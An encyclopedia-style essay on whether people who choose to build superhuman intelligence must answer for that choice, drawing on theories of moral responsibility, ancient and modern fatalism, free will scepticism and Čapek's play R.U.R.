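# Human responsibility for choices about superhuman intelligence

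## What it means to answer for a choice about superintelligence

Responsibility for superhuman intelligence is a problem in moral philosophy and, increasingly, in public policy. The question is whether people whose choices bear on a future of machines smarter than themselves, or of successors who are no longer human, owe anyone an account of those choices. People argued about versions of this question long before computers existed. One side holds that anyone who makes such a choice owes reasons that others can test. Some opponents think the outcome will come whatever anyone does, some that no single person's choice makes a difference to it, and some that human beings have too little control over their own conduct to be responsible for anything so large.

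Suppose a company offers an engineer a job training a system meant to surpass human intelligence. She doubts whether anyone should build such a system, and tells the recruiter so. He replies that it will be built with or without her. Nobody is threatening her, she could live comfortably on what she earns now, and she has a week to decide.

Engineers do get offers like this. Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind Google DeepMind's game-playing programs. In September 2026 it took on six more "cofounders", some of them DeepMind veterans (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

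Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A program that surpasses people only at chess or only at mathematics does not qualify. Some people now use the word more loosely. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November 2026, and Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* applied the new name to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon do so in all. This looser sense includes machines that already exist, whereas in the stricter sense the engineer is deciding about something she cannot inspect beforehand.

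A posthuman is a being descended from humans or made by them, but so different that it no longer counts as human. A distant descendant with a rebuilt genome and brain might be one, and so might a human mind running as software, if that is possible. A superintelligence could also count as posthuman, since people would have made it, but a posthuman need not be more intelligent than people alive today.

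### Three senses of responsibility

Calling the engineer responsible for taking the job may mean, first, that the act expressed her own judgement or character, which philosophers call attributability. If she signs because she thinks the benefits are worth the danger, other people can learn something about her from her signature. They could not learn this if a hypnotist had planted the wish to sign. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, describes such an implanted attitude as "just visiting".

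Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility", which shaped the modern debate, distinguished attributability from accountability, the sense in which an agent is open to blame, sanction or a duty of repair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson did not think attributability shallow, because what people do out of their own values shows where they stand on things that matter. But accountability raises questions of fairness because it brings demands and adverse treatment. Someone whose upbringing made decent standards overwhelmingly hard to learn may deserve gentler blame, even though the act was fully theirs. *The Physiognomy of Responsibility* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2011) describes the contrast as one between being responsible and holding responsible.

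Answerability is the sense in which others can fairly ask an agent to give reasons for what she did. Scanlon's way of marking it off is to compare two questions. "Why do you think you can treat me this way?" is a proper thing to ask someone. "Why are you so tall?", in the same accusing tone, is not, because nobody has reasons for being tall. Intentions and decisions are open to the first kind of question whatever caused them. (Scanlon's own word here was "accountable", which Watson and others use for liability to blame.)

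Suppose the engineer takes the job because the idea of a thinking machine has fascinated her since she was twelve, and would still fascinate her even if she judged the project reckless. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues for three distinct conceptions of responsibility, and on his view this fascination could be attributable to her without her being answerable for it. People may fairly call her obsessive or romantic for it, but she would have no reasons to give if they asked her to justify it.

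Or suppose she signs after careful thought and breaks no promise. Her friends may ask her to defend the decision, and may think less of her judgement if she defends it poorly. But that alone doesn't entitle anyone to punish her. For Shoemaker, accountability applies when a person flouts the demands that define a relationship, as she would if she later hid a bad test result from colleagues who relied on her for it. His 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties each sense of responsibility to a different object of assessment, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises: attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns regard for others.

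People can also have a duty to repair harm that was not their fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes liability to compensate from blameworthiness using the example of a customer who slips and breaks a vase in a shop. He could hardly have avoided it, yet most people think he owes the owner something. A company whose system did damage that nobody could have foreseen might be in the same position.

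Angela Smith thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), she holds that to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to demands to justify it, and that what Shoemaker calls accountability is the same thing in cases where somebody has violated an obligation. Shoemaker had contrasted two versions of a marriage. In one, George gives Martha the carnations she dislikes every anniversary, and she quietly gives up on him. In the other, he has affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility in these cases, but Smith thinks George is answerable for his conduct in both and that the affairs are a much worse offence. Martha might also lose her temper over the carnations, and it would be odd if her outburst changed the kind of responsibility George bore.

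This seems persuasive about George, but less so about the engineer's childhood fascination. Smith believes that such deep attachments usually rest on reasons, though she concedes that examples will not settle the point. Even if Smith is right, the separate words remain useful, because an excuse may limit what other people can do to the engineer but still leave her with their question to answer.

Smith writes "in principle" because there may be nobody in a position to demand the person's reasons. This matters more for superintelligence than in the carnations example, because the engineer may be dead before people born after she signs are old enough to question her. On Smith's account, the engineer is still answerable, provided that it makes sense to ask for her reasons.

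### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept at least two conditions on moral responsibility. The agent must have had the right sort of control over what she did and known certain things about it.

People who are forced or coerced lack control over what they do, and Aristotle listed coercion and force of circumstances among the excuses. Neither applies to the engineer, so by ordinary standards she controls whether she signs. She does not control whether the system comes to exist, which is what the recruiter's remark is about. Responsibility for results is usually derived from responsibility for acts, so someone who is responsible for an act and could have foreseen its results is responsible for them as well. This principle is hard to apply to large joint projects. In Christopher Kutz's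 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, the Allies sent far more aircraft than they needed to bomb Dresden, and each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz thinks that in such a case we should judge each pilot's intention to take part.

Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, rejects the control condition as a general requirement for blame. He holds that when blame is appropriate, it is usually because of some fact about a person's attitudes, and people do not control their attitudes. He allows that some moral reactions may have stricter conditions than others.

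The knowledge condition is harder to apply here. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists four things an agent may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it. In its example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, which starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it and breaks her arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The engineer has no such excuse for the act itself. She knows what the system is for, has moral doubts about it, and knows that she can say no, but she lacks a clear view of the consequences.

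Philosophers disagree about how precisely an agent must foresee a harm to be blameworthy for it. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think she must believe that an event of just the kind that occurred could result from her action. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough for her to believe that somebody might get hurt. The two standards will seldom differ much for a treadmill, but they could differ almost completely for a superintelligence. Nobody has seen such a machine go wrong, so its makers may never have considered the particular disaster that happens. In that case they would not be to blame under the stricter standard, but most of them could be under the looser one, because the general danger is well known.

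Expert opinion in late 2026 shows that people can be unsure how superintelligence will develop and still know roughly how bad the outcome could be. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The title is one expert's admission of error. Two months earlier, the research organisation RAND had advised the United States to keep its options open because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. But one stated purpose of RAND's strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, is to "ensure humanity's survival with agency".

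Ignorance is not always an excuse, either. John might have thrown away, unread, the operating booklet the fitness centre gave him when he started work. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an act by which a person causes her own later ignorance. The engineer would commit one if she deleted her employer's safety reports unopened. Even then, Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy would blame her for what she did in ignorance only if she had earlier knowingly done wrong by staying ignorant. Others would blame her more readily. Alexander Guerrero, for example, argues that a person is often blameworthy for going ahead even when she is only uncertain whether the act is wrong.

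Much of what the engineer does not know cannot be looked up. She could work conscientiously all week and still not find out how a mind far beyond her own will behave. Theories of culpable ignorance deal mostly with people who could have looked up what they didn't know, so they apply to her only partly.

### Before and after the choice

The discussion so far has been about blame after the fact, which philosophers call retrospective responsibility. On the day of the offer, the engineer has to work out what she ought to do, which is a question of prospective responsibility. A ship's captain has prospective responsibility for the ship's safety, which is why people hold him retrospectively responsible if it sinks.

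Blame depends on duties, so people who disagree about someone's duties will also disagree about whether that person is to blame. People who regard voluntary euthanasia as mercy and people who regard it as murder will judge the same doctor in opposite ways, even if they agree about what the doctor did and knew. The engineer's duties are at least as unsettled. Perhaps she ought to refuse, or to accept and work on safeguards, or to accept and warn the public if the safeguards fail. But it is unfair to hold her fully responsible for failing in an unrealistic duty, and preventing superintelligence would be an unrealistic duty for one employee.

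Signing would also give her duties that she does not have now. Scanlon calls this kind of responsibility, in which a person changes what she owes by consenting or taking on an obligation, "substantive responsibility," and he distinguishes it from the question of whether blame is appropriate.

Companies also have prospective responsibilities, and some of their leaders have begun to propose what these should be. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

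Uncertainty matters differently before and after the choice. Afterwards, the engineer may be excused because she did not know. During her week of thinking, her uncertainty excuses nothing yet, but she has to weigh it, and it may be a reason to ask more questions or to wait. Similarly, she can use the recruiter's remark now as a reason for signing, or later as an excuse for having signed.

### Four views and the excuses they offer

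The recruiter may have meant only that another engineer would take the job if this one declined. This is the replaceability argument, which excuses an act because someone else would have done the same. Some broader views about choice lie behind it, and the engineer's answer to people who later ask why she signed would depend on which of them she held.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including choices. If it is true, she could say that her signature followed from events before her birth, which she could not control. A little randomness in nature would not obviously undermine this excuse. In his 1986 lectures, Scanlon discusses what he calls the Causal Thesis, the view that human decisions follow from earlier events by the same kinds of law as everything else, whether with certainty or only with some probability.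 He thinks the apparent threat to morality is much the same either way.

Fatalism is the thesis that an outcome will happen whatever anyone chooses. People often confuse it with determinism, but a determinist can say that superintelligence exists because engineers chose to build it, and that their choices had causes. A fatalist engineer would say that superintelligence would have come even if she and everyone like her had refused to build it.

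Technological determinism is the narrower claim that technology develops along a course that people's decisions do little to alter. People could still have a great deal of freedom in the rest of life. The engineer's excuse would be that once the chips and training methods were good enough, a machine of this kind was the next step, and that refusing to build it could at most have changed when it was built or in which country.

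A deflationary view of agency holds that human choice explains less, or can justify less, than people suppose, so people have less to answer for. One such view draws on Thomas Nagel's work on moral luck. Nobody chooses their temperament or circumstances, or controls how their actions turn out, and Nagel observed that when we subtract all of this, "the area of genuine agency" may shrink to nothing. He did not fully accept the sceptical conclusion. An engineer who did would not need to call superintelligence inevitable. She could say that a gift for mathematics, a teacher who noticed it and a city full of AI companies account for nearly all of her decision, and that the remainder is too small to deserve blame or praise.

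## Fatalism, free will scepticism and the duty to give reasons

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers knew an argument much like the recruiter's. They called it the idle argument, because anyone who followed it consistently would stop doing anything. It survives in Cicero's *De Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC that H. Rackham translated into English in 1942, and it concerns a sick person who is wondering whether to call a doctor:

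1. If fate has it that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has it that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled on one or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". If the statement "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity, the same reasoning leads to the same conclusion, so people who don't believe in fate have to answer the argument too.

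Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, could not reject the third premise, because he believed that everything happens by fate. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". He thought some facts are simple, so that if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it does not follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman, because his sleeping with his wife is fated too. Similarly, it would be wrong to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events co-fated. The patient's recovery may be co-fated with her call to the doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

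His reply works because the first premise can mean two things. It may mean only that a patient who is going to recover will recover, with the doctor's visit already counted in. This is trivially true and compatible with the doctor's saving her life. Or it may mean that she would recover even if she did not call the doctor, which would make the call pointless but is false of any illness that patients survive only with a doctor's help. The argument seems sound only to a reader who accepts the premise in the first sense and then draws the conclusion from the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, Chrysippus's reply seems exactly right, although fatalism might still make deliberation irrational in some other way.

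Carneades, a sceptical critic of the Stoics, rejected the whole class of co-fated events and preferred a different argument. If everything has antecedent causes, he reasoned, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Carneades was asking whether the call is up to the patient, not whether it would help her. Around AD 200 Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle, also used the idle argument against the Stoics. Most modern scholars have thought that he misunderstood them. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) accepts this verdict on many of his arguments, but defends one version of the idle argument as a real difficulty for the Stoics.

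### A test for fatalism

A little probability makes the difference between fatalism and determinism exact. An outcome O is fated for an agent if it is equally probable under every act open to her:

P(O | a) = P(O | b), for all acts a and b open to her.

Here P(O | a) means the chance that O would happen if she did a. This can differ from how often O happens among people who do a. People who call doctors are usually sicker than people who don't, so they may recover less often even though the doctors help them.

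Suppose the patient has an infection that antibiotics usually cure, or else a disease that nobody can treat. With invented numbers, her situation might be any of these:

| The patient's situation | Chance of recovery if she calls | Chance of recovery if she does not | Is recovery or death fated for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |
| Untreatable disease | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
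| Treatable infection in a deterministic world | 1 | 0 | No |

In the deterministic world, her upbringing, her fever and the laws of nature together determine that she will call, that the doctor will come and that the drug will work. The chance that she calls is 1, so her chance of recovery is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. Her recovery is certain, but it still depends completely on the call. Someone who decides not to call the doctor because the future is already fixed wrongly assumes that a certain outcome can't depend on what they do.

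The phrase "open to her" raises a difficulty. If an act is open only when the past and the laws of nature allow it, only one act is open to a patient in a deterministic world. Every outcome would then count as fated, because the test would have only one number and nothing to compare it with. A determinist who uses the test must therefore mean something weaker, for instance that an act is open when the patient would do it if she decided to. Carneades would probably have objected that this evades the problem, but it is the sense that matters to a sick person, who wants to know what would happen if she picked up the telephone.

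The test can also give different answers for different people. A patient under anaesthetic may be unable to affect whether she survives, but her surgeon may affect it a great deal. And even if one outcome is fated for an agent, others may not be. A doctor who cannot cure a dying woman can still relieve her pain, and he cannot justify lying to her about her illness by saying she would have died anyway.

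Whether superintelligence is fated, for the engineer or for anyone else, is therefore a factual question that neither logic nor determinism can settle. The recruiter needs evidence about what would happen if the engineer refused, and someone who thinks technology follows a fixed course needs much more. Even if superintelligence is fated, the engineer could still be answerable for what she does on the project, including what she tells her colleagues about its dangers.

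### Taylor's naval commander

The most famous modern argument for fatalism is in Richard Taylor's *Fatalism* (1962). Taylor wanted to prove fatalism from premises that nearly all philosophers of his time accepted, without appealing to God or the laws of physics. He starts with a man opening his morning newspaper. If the paper carries a certain headline, there was a naval battle yesterday, and if it carries a different one, there was not. Nobody thinks the reader can choose which headline he will see, because he has no power over whether there was a battle.

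Taylor then imagines a naval commander about to issue his orders. One order will ensure a battle tomorrow, and the other will ensure that there is none. If an order ensures a battle, then the battle is a necessary condition of the order, in the sense that the order cannot occur without it. Taylor also assumes that nobody can perform an act if some condition necessary for it is missing "at the same or any other time". He reasons as follows:

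1. If there will be a battle tomorrow, the commander cannot give the order that ensures peace, because a condition necessary for that order (no battle tomorrow) is missing.
2. If there will be no battle tomorrow, he cannot give the order that ensures a battle, for the same reason.
3. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there will not.
4. So there is one order that he cannot give.

The same reasoning applies to every act that anyone fails to perform. Taylor concludes that we ought to think about the future as we already think about the past. He sees only one tolerable way to avoid this conclusion, which is to hold, as Aristotle did on one interpretation, that statements about tomorrow's battle are not yet true or false. But if someone said in 1972 that Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National, most people would say that he was right when he said it, which this view denies.

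The main objection is to Taylor's assumption about missing conditions, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, yields fatalism suspiciously fast. Suppose a patient doesn't telephone her doctor. Telephoning is, trivially, a necessary condition of telephoning, and it is missing. So by Taylor's principle she could not have telephoned, and the argument needs no premise about a naval battle. A more plausible principle is that a person cannot perform an act if it lacks a necessary condition that she has no power to bring about. The commander does seem to have the power to bring about peace, by giving the other order. To show that he doesn't, Taylor would have to assume the fatalism he set out to prove.

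In his 1985 undergraduate thesis, the novelist David Foster Wallace found another fault in the argument. *Wallace, Free Choice, and Fatalism* (Sher, 2015) reconstructs the thesis, which distinguishes two possible meanings of Taylor's conclusion. The first is that one of the orders is already impossible on the morning of the decision. The second is that on the following day, once no battle has occurred, it is impossible that the commander ordered one. Only the first is fatalism, and Wallace argued that Taylor's premises support only the second. Sher thinks Wallace may have shifted the burden of proof to Taylor's defenders, which falls short of refuting every version of the argument.

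Even if Taylor were right, his argument would not help the recruiter. His kind of fatalist thinks people never have the power to do anything except what they actually do. The philosopher John Martin Fischer defines fatalism similarly, and the Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) notes that this definition does not imply that human actions have no influence on the future. The chance of a battle is 1 if the commander gives one order and 0 if he gives the other, so by the formal test the battle is not fated for him. An engineer convinced by Taylor could say that she had no power to refuse the job, but not that refusing would have made no difference.

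### Scepticism about deserved blame

Free will sceptics also deny that people have the control that responsibility seems to need, and most of them don't rely on anything like Taylor's logic. The simplest case for scepticism is the Basic Argument, which Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, states in several versions. In outline:

1. People act as they do because of how they are, mentally speaking.
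2. So nobody is truly responsible for an act unless she is truly responsible for at least part of her mental make-up.
3. She could be responsible for that only if she had deliberately made herself that way.
4. But she would have made that choice in the light of values and preferences she already had, and she would have to be responsible for those too.
5. This would take an earlier choice, guided by still earlier values, and so on without end.
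6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

At twenty, the engineer might have tried to talk herself out of her childhood fascination with thinking machines, and she might have succeeded. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that whether she tried, and how well it went, would have depended on what she was already like. If a random event in her brain had decided the outcome, that would only have been good or bad luck, so his argument does not depend on whether determinism is true.

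Cicero would have disagreed. He describes Stilpo, a philosopher of Megara who was by nature fond of drink and women but trained himself so thoroughly that nobody ever saw a trace of either weakness. Cicero grants that natural causes may give people their vices, but he credits Stilpo's self-control to will, effort and training. Strawson would question whether Stilpo was responsible for having that will.

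The word "truly" is important in this argument, and Strawson explains it with the story of heaven and hell. If people are truly responsible for what they do, it is at least intelligible to suppose that God could justly torment some of them for ever and reward others with bliss. Nobody has to believe in hell to understand this idea, and Strawson thinks that many atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility. If the Basic Argument is sound, it is ultimately as just to punish people for what they do as for the natural colour of their hair. Strawson reports that only two of his students, both religious, had rejected the argument in fifteen years.

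Some philosophers think Strawson's argument proves too little. Most people, they say, have never supposed that they created themselves, so they can't have been claiming a kind of responsibility that requires self-creation. Others accept that luck in one's character sometimes excuses, as when somebody suffers an abusive childhood, but deny that it always does. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Strawson replies that their conditions for responsibility may be good ones but cannot make punishment ultimately fair.

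Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), he defends hard incompatibilism, the view that people lack the free will needed for what he calls basic desert. A person deserves blame in this basic sense if she deserves it simply because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. Pereboom describes four cases in which a man named Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at birth to reason that way. In the third, strict training at home made him selfish, and in the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. In each case Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame when the neuroscientists control him, and that no difference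 between the cases is large enough to make him deserve it in the fourth.

Michael McKenna, a compatibilist, replies that if we are confident that an ordinary murderer is responsible, and the cases really are alike, perhaps the manipulated Plum is responsible too. This seems hard to believe of a man whose brain somebody is adjusting from outside, but McKenna only needs to make readers less sure that Plum isn't responsible.

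Pereboom does not think indeterminism would help. He argues that if earlier events leave a decision open, nothing about the agent settles which way it goes. He allows that agents might settle decisions by a special causal power of their own, but finds this hard to fit with our best physical theories.

Both arguments are about accountability, in particular the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. They don't undermine attributability. Strawson's first premise is that what people do comes from how they are, so the engineer's signature still shows what she values. They also don't undermine answerability. Strawson begins the longer version of his argument by restricting it to actions people perform for reasons, and anyone who acted for a reason has something to say when asked why.

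Pereboom thinks that we may ask a wrongdoer why she did it and whether she now thinks it was right, because her answers may help to improve her conduct, protect other people and repair a relationship. He would also restrain dangerous people without supposing that they deserve it, as public health officials quarantine carriers of a serious disease. On his view, a government could close a reckless laboratory and could probably make it pay for the damage, but could not make its staff suffer simply on the grounds that they deserved it.

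### Resentment

P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, thought that this debate began in the wrong place. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he started from feelings such as gratitude, resentment and hurt, which people have in response to each other's good will, ill will or indifference. He called these feelings the reactive attitudes.

We give up resentment in two kinds of situation. If a man treads on my hand because someone pushed him, I stop resenting what he did but go on treating him as a normal person. If he is a small child or is badly deranged, I may stop seeing him as someone to resent, and think instead about how to manage or treat him. Strawson called this second stance the objective attitude. He argued that determinism gives us no general reason for either response. It does not imply that everyone who injures someone was pushed or didn't know what he was doing. And it cannot imply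 that everyone is abnormal, since abnormality could not be universal.

He added that, whatever theory people accepted, they could not in practice take the objective attitude towards everybody for ever. If they could choose to, the rational way to decide would be to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and whether determinism was true would not bear on that.

Readers have often taken Strawson's main point to be psychological, that people cannot give up resentment. Others take it to be conceptual, that nobody can question a whole practice using notions that the practice itself created. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that neither reading would lead us to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent of a kind of contradiction, as he does twice in the central passage.

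If the psychological reading were right, sceptics could easily answer, as Strawson's son Galen does, that being unable to stop believing something does not make it true. In the interview *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Galen Strawson maintains that the impossibility of free will can be proved with complete certainty, but admits that he can't really accept it himself.

Pereboom's answer is more constructive. He thinks resentment and indignation normally involve the belief that the offender deserves a hostile response, and that this belief can be false even if everybody holds it. But he doesn't recommend treating everyone objectively. Parents who have given up anger can still be hurt or disappointed by what a child did, tell her so and expect her to apologise. He believes love and most of what people value in friendship would also survive.

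This looks like a good reply to the claim that life without resentment would be unbearably cold, but it is less clear that it answers the point about excuses. A victim who hears that her attacker was deranged learns something about him in particular, whereas if determinism is true, everyone's acts have causes, including hers and those of anybody who offers the excuse. Pereboom designed the story of Plum to show that causes of a kind that everyone's acts have might still excuse, and how persuasive readers find it seems to depend mostly on how alike they think the cases are.

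### What deliberation commits people to

The engineer has a week to decide whether to sign, and she can't settle the question with a theory of free will. Suppose she becomes certain on Monday that the past fixes everything she does. On Tuesday she still has to choose, and her new belief doesn't help, because it would be equally true whether she signed or refused. She has to consider the reasons for each.

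Immanuel Kant based a defence of freedom on something like this. In the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that every being that "cannot act otherwise than under the idea of freedom" really is free in a practical respect. In *Freedom and Commitment* (2026), Galen Strawson interprets Kant as holding, at least in this passage, that people are free partly because they cannot help believing they are.

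Believing something does not usually make it true in this way, but Strawson imagines a prize draw in which the winner must have a prime-numbered ticket and also believe that he has won. He thinks freedom might conceivably be like this, though he calls the idea paradoxical. He also thinks the phrase "in a practical respect" does not weaken the claim that people are free, because people who are really free when they act are really free.

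More recent philosophers have tried to assume less. Hilary Bok, in *Freedom and Responsibility* (1998), distinguishes a theoretical standpoint, from which we explain and predict what people do, from a practical standpoint, from which we decide what to do. Someone who is deliberating can't replace her decision with a prediction of it, because until she has decided she is still working out what to do. A machine that could tell her beforehand what she will decide would complicate this. For Bok, her alternatives are the acts she would perform if she chose them. This is the weaker sense of "open" that the test for fatalism needed.

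To deliberate is to look for reasons for or against an act. Once the engineer has decided in this way, there is an answer to the question of why she signed, even if it is a bad one. She cannot claim that the question makes no sense when applied to her, because she was asking it herself all week.

Someone who deliberates has reasons for her choice, but it doesn't follow that she owes them to anyone. A man who spends an hour choosing a tie can decline to explain his choice. Scanlon supplies the missing step in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argues that an act is wrong if other people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On this view, someone whose choice endangers others has to ask, while she is deliberating, whether she could justify it to them. If they later ask for the justification, they are asking for something she should already have looked for. Anyone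 who rejects Scanlon's theory needs another account of why the people at risk are entitled to ask, because the facts about deliberation don't provide one.

Galen Strawson could object that all this shows only that people must deliberate, and perhaps that they must feel free while they do it, not that they deserve blame for the result. His 1994 paper describes a man who means to spend his last ten-pound note on a cake, then sees a collector shaking a tin for Oxfam. It seems completely clear to the man that the choice is up to him, and it would seem so even if he accepted the Basic Argument. Strawson thinks our belief in true responsibility comes from experiences like this, but he insists that each step of the man's thinking still results from things for which the man is not ultimately responsible.

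Strawson seems to be right about deserved blame. In an example of John Locke's, a man wakes up in a room with a friend he is glad to see and stays to talk, not knowing that someone has locked the door. He may deliberate about whether to leave, and to do so he must treat leaving as possible, although it isn't. So having to treat a choice as open doesn't prove that it was open. If deserved blame requires a choice that was really open, the fact that someone deliberated doesn't show that they deserve blame.

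The example also shows that a person can be answerable for a choice without having had open alternatives. Suppose the man had promised to meet his wife, and she asks why he didn't come. He can't truthfully blame the locked door, since he never tried it. He stayed because he was enjoying the conversation, and that is the reason she is asking for. Similarly, if an engineer learns years later that her signature was inevitable, she has learned something about its causes, but the people who live with the consequences can still ask what she thought justified it.

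Several philosophers who defend answerability are willing to give up desert. Scanlon considers it morally indefensible to hold that wrongdoers' suffering is a good thing in itself. Bok compares guilt to heartbreak. When a love affair ends, a person's pain is part of understanding what she has lost, not a penalty she imposes on herself. In Bok's view, the pain of guilt is likewise part of understanding that one has done wrong.

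If the engineer refuses to explain herself, people can respond without claiming that she deserves to suffer. They can stop trusting her, decline to work with her, or pass laws requiring companies to publish their reasons before they build superhuman intelligence. These responses give some force to an obligation that a sceptic might otherwise consider unenforceable and therefore weak.

Another objection to the argument is that determinists contradict themselves whenever they deliberate. Taylor thought that a fatalist would find deliberation pointless, because people deliberate only about what they believe to be in their power. Pereboom replies on behalf of determinists that a deliberator need only be uncertain which act she will perform and believe that her deliberation will make a difference to which one it is. An engineer who believes in determinism can satisfy both conditions. Deliberating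 would contradict her beliefs only if she thought that she would act the same way however she deliberated, and hardly anybody thinks that about signing a contract.

### Does doubting free will change how people behave?

P. F. Strawson thought that the rational way to decide about resentment would be to weigh the gains and losses. Psychologists have tried to measure one possible loss, which is that people who stop believing in free will may take its absence as permission to behave badly. That would be a reason to worry about scepticism, but not evidence that it is false.

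Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known experiments in 2008. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage presented free will as an illusion, and the other did not mention it. The students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it and solve the problems honestly. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear on about 14 problems, compared with about 10 for the others.

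In the second experiment, 122 students read a series of statements that supported free will, supported determinism or concerned neither. They then answered reasoning questions for a dollar per correct answer. Some of them marked their own work, shredded their answer sheets and paid themselves. In this group, the students who had read the determinist statements took more money than the rest, and more than students earned when an experimenter did the marking. Vohs and Schooler could not check the shredded answers, so they inferred from the higher payments that these students had cheated.

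These results became famous, but other researchers have had trouble repeating them. The Open Science Collaboration included the arithmetic experiment among the hundred psychology studies it repeated for a 2015 report. Its replicators used roughly twice as many participants and found no significant difference in cheating. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) ran five studies using the same or very similar materials, with between 162 and 982 participants in each. They had difficulty even shifting people's beliefs about free will reliably, and they found no consistent link between those beliefs and cheating.

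In 2023, Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler, published a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them previously unpublished. They found that texts attacking free will weaken belief in it by 0.29 of a standard deviation on average and strengthen belief in determinism by 0.17. But after correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that these changes in belief affected anything else, including moral behaviour.

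This is fairly good evidence that reading a sceptical essay does not make people cheat much more. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a firm conviction, because the essays change belief so little. Suppose that lowering belief in free will by one standard deviation raised cheating by 0.2 standard deviations. An essay that lowered belief by 0.29 standard deviations would then raise cheating by only about 0.06, and an experimenter would need more than 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. A student who has just read Crick for a few minutes is also very different from an engineer who has believed for years that nobody deserves blame for anything.

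## From Čapek to Jonas: inventors' excuses and a new duty to the future, 1920 to 1979

### The directors of Rossum's Universal Robots

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and staged in Prague in January 1921, introduced the word "robot", which Čapek credited to his brother Josef. The robots are living creatures. A company on a remote island mixes artificial flesh in vats, assembles it into workers at a cost of $120 each and sells them all over the world. Factories buy them to save on wages, governments arm them, and the robots eventually kill every human being but one. Shortly before the killing, while the robots stand silently outside the garden fence, the company's directors discuss who is to blame.

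Harry Domin, the general manager, offers the excuse that paradise is destined to come. In the opening scene he tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that robots will soon make so much of everything that nothing will cost anything, and people will live only to perfect themselves. When she asks whether this will really happen, he says that it "couldn't possibly not happen". Before there are any victims, he already excuses the terrible things that may happen first by saying they "just can't be avoided".

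Domin's conduct doesn't match this speech. Six months before the revolt, he orders a gunboat as a precaution. When he thinks the revolt has failed, he plans a factory in every country, each making robots that will hate all the others, so that they can never unite again. He must have foreseen the danger and believed that his decisions affected it. When Alquist, the head of construction, says that the shareholders only wanted their dividend, Domin shouts that he did it for himself, because he hated poverty and wanted mankind to be its own master. He claims the dream as his own but treats the deaths as a stage that history had to pass through, although both came from the same decisions.

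Busman, the commercial director, does the accounts during the siege and offers a different excuse. He says the company made too many robots, and once they were stronger than people a revolt had to come. In David Wyllie's translation, Domin asks whether they are all at fault and Busman replies "You're quite right". This sounds like a confession, but Busman then says that supply and demand governed production, not the managing director. The whole world wanted robots, he says, and every greedy new order "added its own pebble to the avalanche". The political scientist Charles Rubin, in *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011), quotes a version in which Busman thinks it "naïve" to suppose that anything but demand controls production. Rubin reads the speech as a refusal to admit any responsibility.

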